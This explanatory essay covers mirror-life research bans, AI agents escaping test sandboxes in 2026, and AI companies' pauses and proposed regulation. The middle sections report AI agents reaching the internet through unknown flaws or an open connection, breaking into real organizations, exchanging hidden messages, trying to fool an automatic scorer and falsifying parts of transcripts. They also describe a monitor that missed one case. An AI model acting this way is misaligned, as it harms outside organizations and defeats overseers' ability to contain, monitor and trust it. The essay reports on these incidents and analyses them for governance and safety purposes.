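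In July 2026, the United States listed the "creation of mirror organisms", in a footnote to its new research policy, among the kinds of work the government will no longer fund. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article on kz24.news, reports that the research organization RAND published a strategy in the same month for preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. The article also reports a warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers and an international conference in Singapore on 28 September. The Economist proposed that countries refuse to fund mirror organisms, monitor orders for unusual biochemical components and limit the help that AI systems can give.

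Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists might now have a way to detect mirror life. Detection could help verify compliance with a ban, but it would be less useful after an escape unless doctors also had a treatment and the bacterium had not spread far.

### Is the fear exaggerated?

Nobody has ever observed a mirror bacterium, so every claim about how it would behave is an inference from ordinary biology. British scientific advisers have pointed out that its reversed molecules might hide it from the immune system but also interfere with how it infects ordinary cells. Many bacteria cause disease by using molecules that fit those of their host, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would often not fit.

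The uncertainty is unusually hard to reduce. Biologists in the 1970s could test their fears about recombinant DNA directly. Scientists today can test how immune cells react to separate mirror molecules, but the only complete test of a mirror bacterium would be to make one. A sceptic could object that the signatories have asked for evidence that nobody is allowed to collect. The signatories could reply that partial tests might still show that the immune system copes well, and that waiting for those tests does little harm while scientists are still far from being able to make the cells.

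Other critics worry that a ban would hold back useful chemistry. Some of the tools that would make mirror proteins cheaply for medicine would also bring a mirror cell closer, so a ban that began too early could deprive patients of useful drugs. Most proposals try to avoid this by allowing mirror molecules and forbidding only cells that can reproduce. The American footnote also refers to organisms, not molecules. But a ban on only the finished cell would let laboratories develop nearly everything needed to make one, and would then depend on every laboratory choosing to stop.

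### Why the warning came so early

The influenza researchers paused after they had made their viruses and written their papers. The mirror-life scientists called for restraint when the technology was, by their own estimate, at least a decade away; *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years. Stopping therefore meant giving up little. No company was selling mirror bacteria, and no country or laboratory was far enough ahead to make its rivals want to catch up. Researchers could also continue working on mirror molecules, which offered most of the foreseeable medical benefit without the danger of a living cell.

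Giving the warning still went somewhat against the scientists' own interests. Kate Adamala, one of the biochemists who had hoped to build mirror cells, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list everything needed to make one and that it was no longer science fiction. Scientists rarely gain from calling their own project too dangerous to finish, which makes their judgement more credible than Fouchier's defence of research he wanted to resume. They could still be wrong about the biology. The biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 also acted against their immediate interests, and they had overestimated the danger.

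Restraint will become harder if mirror bacteria become easier to make. A few specialized laboratories can watch each other and would lose their reputations by breaking an agreement. If hundreds of laboratories could build a mirror bacterium, one careless or malicious group could undo the restraint of all the others, and the work could be hidden indoors, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was. Governments have time before that happens to agree on funding bans and checks on suppliers, while few people have anything to lose from them.

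## AI systems that left their test environments in 2026

AI companies test their most capable systems on isolated computers before release, much as biologists study dangerous germs in sealed laboratories. In 2026, several AI systems escaped this isolation or found a connection left open, and broke into the computers of real organizations.

### Why companies test AI for hacking ability

The systems were AI agents, which are programs that are built on a language model and can use tools such as a web browser and take many steps without asking a person. An agent that finds weaknesses in software could help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them, so developers measure this ability before release to decide what protection a model needs. In a common test, called "capture the flag", the agent must break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden data.

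The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with little or no internet access. Released models have other safeguards, including programs called classifiers that detect and block dangerous activity. Developers switch these safeguards off during the tests because they would hide what the model can do. This leaves the sandbox as the main protection for outsiders against an agent with orders to attack computers.

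A sandbox can fail because someone misconfigured a well-designed barrier or because the agent defeated it. The testers may also have chosen to proceed with weak barriers or little monitoring.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. The agents' sandbox had no direct internet connection, but they could use an internal service that supplied software. They found previously unknown flaws in this service and reached the internet through it.

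OpenAI had received several warnings. Agents first got out through the service on 26 May, during training. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and messages that agents were leaving for each other. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to similar activity, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, closed the routes they knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's incident response leaders had not yet grasped that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

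Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then studied the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they should have been isolated from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

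Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had an impossible task. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI described the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data, but assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As far as the reviewers could tell, it made no such check, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It still ran commands on the company's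 live systems and downloaded private code.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A new alarm at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to link the breach to the company's models the next day. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July, ten days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and eight weeks after agents first reached the internet through the faulty service.

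The agents did get past a barrier, and a routine check of its settings would not have revealed flaws that nobody knew about. But OpenAI could have stopped the tests in June or kept them paused for longer in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized OpenAI's report as an account of warnings that the company had missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI has since removed the service from the environment where agents run. It now requires stronger isolation for risky code and has added a second, independent layer of network controls. It has extended automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and tests, and estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

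### An open connection at an outside tester

OpenAI's announcement prompted its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations. An outside company, Irregular, had built these tests. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

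In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

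Anthropic began its review on 23 July and by the next day had found all three incidents, the earliest from April. It started notifying the organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, in the US House of Representatives, later wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

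This criticism gained support in August, when Anthropic was collecting records for METR and found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly treated the internet as a simulation. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points midway through its incident, varying the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that its behaviour was reckless. In a simulated version of the incident,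 Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

The open connection was a configuration error that a check before the test would have revealed. Anthropic's choices made the error more dangerous. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests had ended.

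Anthropic has now installed a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a sandbox as they happen. It has also asked outside testers to follow several rules:

- verify before every test that the sandbox is sealed;
- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real tests begin;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
- monitor the agent during the test, and stop it if it goes outside the permitted targets.

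Testers should also tell an agent not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access, because the instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open and the claim is false.

*Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in August Meta began investigating a similar case, in which one of its models hacked another company during a security test. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), an article for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reported that while Irregular tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, its practice networks were connected to the real internet. If so, Meta's incident probably had the same cause as Anthropic's.

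### Incidents outside the AI companies

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the institute found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs.

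Another AI agent, run by an independent security researcher, left its test environment in October. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how the agent, ARTEX, got into the American technology company WorkOS and took customers' names, contact details and parts of their correspondence. The intrusion began by 25 October, but WorkOS noticed it only on 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a system. By then ARTEX had finished downloading the data. The researcher came forward, called the intrusion an accident and said he had deleted everything. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that his tool was responsible, but nobody has publicly explained how it got out.

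The best-documented incidents had different combinations of causes.

| Incident | Wrong configuration | Agent defeated a barrier | Testers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Not the main cause | Yes, through unknown flaws | Continued testing despite warnings |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes, an open internet connection | No | Relied on one layer of defence and monitored too little |
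| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | Deliberately gave the model internet access |

### Can better engineering prevent this?

One reading is that containment fell behind the agents' abilities but can catch up. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Many of the missing safeguards already existed. OpenAI, for example, monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but not most of its research work. It also found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during the same test when given the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. The companies made many of their repairs within weeks.

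Additional barriers can help a great deal when a company runs so many tests. Suppose a sandbox lets an agent out in one of every 10,000 runs. In 141,000 runs, the company can expect about 14 escapes. If it adds an equally good barrier that fails independently of the first, the chance of any escape across all those runs falls to about one in 700.

OpenAI's agents made that kind of independence hard to achieve because they shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery could let hundreds of others through the same gap. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained control of the software service using material that earlier agents had left behind. Unlike the tsunami at Fukushima, an agent with an impossible task may keep searching until it finds the weakest barrier. Engineers therefore need to test their barriers with agents at least as capable as the ones they intend to contain,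 which both companies have started to do.

Anthropic also tested a new monitor, which read the model's reasoning, on records of the old incidents. It missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it, too, to treat the internet as a simulation. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. This favours safeguards that don't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing.

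### Speed, outsourcing and competition

The other reading is that the conditions in which the companies work are to blame. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's admission that by the spring of 2026 it was creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. Some of these rewarded cheating or set tasks that were impossible without it. Anthropic suspects that faults it failed to remove contributed to the later incidents. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

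Outsourcing contributed to Anthropic's incidents. Either Anthropic or Irregular could have checked the connection, but neither did. A shared supplier's mistake can also affect several developers at once, though every customer benefits when the supplier fixes its networks.

The evidence that competition caused the lapses is much weaker. In the spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, which a company determined to beat its rivals at any cost would be unlikely to do. That effort overlooked outside testers, but inexperience could explain this as well as haste could. The UK institute and the researcher behind ARTEX were not racing to release a model, yet their agents also entered systems without permission. Competition may still have set the general pace of work, even if nobody thought about a rival when deciding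 whether to stop a particular test.

The companies also learned from each other despite their rivalry. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own breaches, much as a public crash investigation lets Airbus learn from a Boeing accident. Nolan (2026) reported that both companies paused some of their training.

### What the published record can decide

The events and the barriers that failed are fairly well documented. Hugging Face detected its attacker independently, and outside reviewers read many of the agents' original transcripts. Managers' reasons for accepting the risks are much less well documented. In the Boeing case, a congressional committee could read internal emails and meeting minutes. But information about AI risks has come mainly from the companies themselves, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out.

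Those accounts have changed. Anthropic's later explanation reflects worse on its models than its first, which makes the correction more credible but also shows how unreliable early accounts can be. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also updated its account, and argues that open, dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting.

The independent review of OpenAI was limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, which chose the period they would study and could remove non-public information from their report. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its repairs. They also had to rely on AI agents to analyse much of the material, though they said the agents were often unreliable. They acknowledged that in some drafting decisions they considered the risk that other companies would stop inviting outside researchers.

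Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, making it look as though the agents had run different commands. OpenAI, however, stated that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but readers can't tell without access to the logs. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before it appeared.

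METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with broad access to transcripts and staff, but that access alone will not let the public check the findings. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this assessment, of how much AI speeds up the company's research, was separate from the hacking inquiry. Anthropic said it removed the evidence because the material could help other developers go faster. Competition therefore limited what outsiders could learn, whether or not competition contributed to the breaches.

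According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to determine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. To find out whether managers cut corners to keep up with a rival, investigators would also need schedules, budgets and staff messages about whether to stop a test.

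## AI companies' attempts to slow down together

Before the breaches of 2026, some AI companies had published policies on when they would stop development. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, set safety measures for each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models reached a level before the measures for it were ready. With narrow exceptions, the promise did not depend on what rivals did.

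### A promise that came to depend on rivals

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made its promise to pause conditional. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

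The new condition resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits for its rival to catch up. But if every company adopted the condition and none had a large lead, no company would have to pause.

The older policies also dealt mainly with releasing finished models and much less with developing them, according to a comment by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them.

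Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed a joint version of the pledge in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after studying the danger and putting adequate precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organize this:

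- each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure;
- developers agree in advance on when they will all pause;
- one auditor tests every participant's models, and they all pause if any model fails;
- the law requires the tests and the pauses.

They warned that a pact among competitors might break antitrust law, which forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. The companies' actions in 2026 most resembled the first version, except that their rivals did not pause with them.

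### Calls for a slowdown and a first pause

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors. According to a summary from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, the report called for leading laboratories to slow or pause training together, under strict conditions, to gain time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In a Tech Trenches blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer recalls dismissing this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism is fair, since such an offer requires nothing of the company making it until the others accept.

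More than 1,100 AI workers also pressed for a slowdown by signing "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to help pace the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to headlines collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

OpenAI then slowed some of its own work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. In this stage of training, a model is rewarded for completing tasks. tbreak, citing the BBC, reports two reasons for the pause: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous hacking. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described this as a pause in frontier training, but OpenAI's newsletter, *pacing our model development*, said that only the largest planned run was on hold, that smaller-scale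 training continued, and that the company had not paused all research or products. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security.

### Amodei's three steps

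On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal the problems that mattered. Now researchers could study deception and cheating directly, and he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

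He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

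Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Amodei expected parts of the second step to need government support because of legal obstacles. For the third step, he suggested starting with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought shared testing before release would be harder to agree on than such a ban, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

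Altman agreed within days and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less persuaded and, according to ETV Bharat, implied that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole.

Altman thought companies could start without a new law or an antitrust exemption. He wrote that OpenAI now prepared a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work would be safe, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. He added, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." Amodei had drawn the same distinction, so both men were agreeing to take more care and accept some delay, but not to pause.

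### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and restricted their internal use. It resumed both training and internal use on 1 October, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public did not learn that the pause was over until 23 October, three weeks later.

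OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services that could let them escape a sandbox, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then patched its software and tightened its network restrictions. It also reported a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on, and Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions. This is good evidence that a pause of even a few days can produce better safeguards.

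METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that might have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set. By November, however, OpenAI was publishing measurements of a later model, GPT-6.2.

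### Six weeks in November

Amodei announced a further delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in full. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about those gaps, Anthropic had no large lead, so its February policy probably didn't require the delay.

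Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Safety, alignment and security research are exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches.

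To see how much such waits might matter, suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. If the company uses the new model immediately, it does as much research in the next 90 days as it would have done in 108 days with the old model.

| Wait before using the new model | Work done in 90 days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 0% |
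| 14 days | 105.2 | About 3% |
| 60 days | 96 | 11% |
| 90 days | 90 | 17% |

The example leaves out gains that build up from one model to the next, but it suggests that the 14-day wait mainly tests the procedure and that only a much longer wait would slow research noticeably.

The wait was part of a larger plan for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for laws that require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wanted speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, and measures to pace the frontier generally.

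On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people" and adopting shared safety standards that change as models improve. According to Tech Trenches, they asked every leading laboratory to commit to not building superintelligence if doing so meant losing control of it, but specified no numerical threshold, date or enforcement body.

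A limit of this kind needs a way to measure capability. Earlier in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI published its own scores, even though they showed competitors how well its models performed.

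The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed this but pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining, and that companies split text differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which its models improved greatly through later stages of training. A speed limit based on perplexity would have missed most of that progress. The scores also reveal a company's strength more clearly than its restraint. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' strength can make a race more dangerous.

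### Who is bound to do what

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own pauses | The company that announces one | Whatever the company decides | Nobody outside |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers of advanced models | Publishing safety procedures and tests, and reporting serious incidents | The states |
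| EU AI Act | Makers of the most capable general models sold in the EU | Assessing and reducing serious risks | The European Commission |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Talks | Nobody |

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will keep its models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim to" have a committee of independent directors review their compliance. If they meet these deadlines, they will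 adopt some of the safeguards that were missing in the summer, but the Accord does not give auditors the power to stop a training run if they find a problem.

The state laws mainly require transparency. Earlier in 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such laws were no longer enough. He proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. He modeled the proposal on the FAA, whose record is mixed because it left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Under Amodei's proposal, the testing would be done by the government or by private bodies that it authorizes and inspects.

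Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already restrict a dangerous model or order its maker to withdraw it from the European market. This gives a company a reason to make a model safe before selling it in Europe, but it would not stop the company from training the model in California or using it there for research.

The United States and China agreed in late September to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The agreement sets no limits on AI and provides for no inspections. The channel could still help if an AI agent escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, whose government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

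### What the companies gave up

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its first product | Release of the first Claude | About six months | Unsure how safe it was |
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | General release of Mythos | About four months | Too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability |
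| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | It did not reliably stay within its limits |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

Amodei described the first delay at the Council on Foreign Relations. He has also said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos.

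In the simplest race models, a company has no reason to slow down unless its rivals do, so these delays are evidence against those models. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model allows for them, because when the hazard is high enough, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if a rival keeps racing. Amodei's fear of a disaster within 6 to 12 months suggests that he thinks the hazard is high.

The companies also had self-interested reasons to slow down. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed breaches by its own models, and another breach would have driven away customers and led to new laws. Anthropic delayed partly to prevent theft of its model weights, which are among its most valuable property. A company might take these steps to protect itself even if it didn't care how fast its rivals went.

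Amodei describes another way one company's restraint can spread. He asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for embedded evaluators, which OpenAI agreed to within days, but less likely to work for delays, which require companies to give up far more. Thezvi also suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job.

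The companies also paused training for only weeks, though they held back releases for months, and training is what makes the next generation more capable. Six weeks is under 3% of the 51 months that Gan's common rule would add to the development of the most advanced AI. The companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relays a *Washington Post* report that raised the same concern about both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company had promised to stop releasing models, but the revenue from these releases helps pay for the next round of training.

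### Doubts about the companies' motives

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, and the blogger accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure is some evidence that the delay was real, but it does not show what Anthropic would otherwise have done with the six weeks.

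Embedded evaluators could settle such questions, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster news of a rival's progress allows pacing to last. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that neither company had given them the full employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Tech Trenches adds that Amodei's essay doesn't arrange for anyone to check the 14-day wait or publish a log of how the new model was used. Anthropic could fix both weaknesses fairly easily by letting evaluators inspect its computing records.

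The timing has also raised suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. The prospectus had warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress and reduce its revenue, which might lead shareholders to resist further delays. The shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. A harder test will come if Anthropic has to choose between a longer delay and a quarter's results. OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

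A related charge is that rich companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Testing, evaluators and a long wait take a much larger share of a new company's money than of Anthropic's. The charge became more credible in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked. Under the draft, the government could ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules. After criticism, an Anthropic employee said the company would change that part.

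Amodei's November proposal is stricter than the draft. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, let states go further in most areas, and leave companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A company's self-interest in supporting a rule is a good reason to read the bill closely, but not to reject the rule. DuPont stood to profit from the ban on CFCs, and the ban still protected the ozone layer.

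### China and the two governments

The most influential objection in Washington is that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. One six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that. The US could accept this once, but a similar delay for every new model would soon eliminate the lead.

He replies that the United States can also slow China, mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips, and that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little. He compares a speed limit to the treaties that capped the number of Soviet and American missiles. But those treaties limited both sides, and inspectors could count missiles. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, which would allow some delay even without China's agreement.

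Neither the US nor the Chinese government wanted a slowdown when Amodei proposed one. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered, "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from making the rules. The two governments agreed to talk later that month, so their positions may change, but so far they haven't agreed to anything that would slow either of them down.

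Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would discover it was wrong, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, the main obstacle is verification, but if not, even a treaty with China that inspectors could enforce would not persuade him to support a stop.
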